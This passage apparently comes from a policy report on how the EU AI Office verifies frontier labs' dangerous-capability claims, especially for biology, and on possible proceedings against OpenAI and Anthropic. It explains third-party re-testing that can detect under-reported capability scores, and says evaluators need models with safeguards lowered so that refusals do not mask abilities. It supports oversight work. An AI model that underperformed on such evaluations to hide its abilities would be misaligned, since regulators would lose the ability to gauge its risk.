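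According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the signatories based their case on cyberattacks and loss of control. Their second request, the more relevant one for biology, was for the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves, including their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. They also asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

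The CBRN contract provides part of that capacity. If Tarnholm reported that Heron had answered 45% of the questions in a virology test correctly, the consortium could run the same test and compare the scores. A result of 60% would suggest that Tarnholm had not tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. But the consortium would need a version of Heron with few safeguards, because refusals could otherwise push the score well below Tarnholm's.

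The European Commission has adopted procedural rules for demanding access to a model. It has to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. During the drafting, companies fought to limit outside evaluators to the interface that customers use. The Commission will now have to decide whether evaluators get more access than that each time it orders an evaluation.

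The rest of a company's case is harder to check. A second team can repeat a test, but it cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack or establish whether 30 points of uplift is the right threshold for restricting a release. The AI Office has to weigh one expert judgement against another on those questions.

### Possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December the Commission was preparing to go beyond requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

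The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies at all. Lawyers have questioned this because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

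The answer would affect CBRN risk too. A company may find during testing that an unreleased model is unusually good at designing toxins. If the exemption covers everything before release, the AI Office could do little about how the company stores the model or which employees can use it, even though a thief or a disgruntled insider could misuse it before launch. If the Commission's reading prevails, the duty to assess the risk would begin during development.
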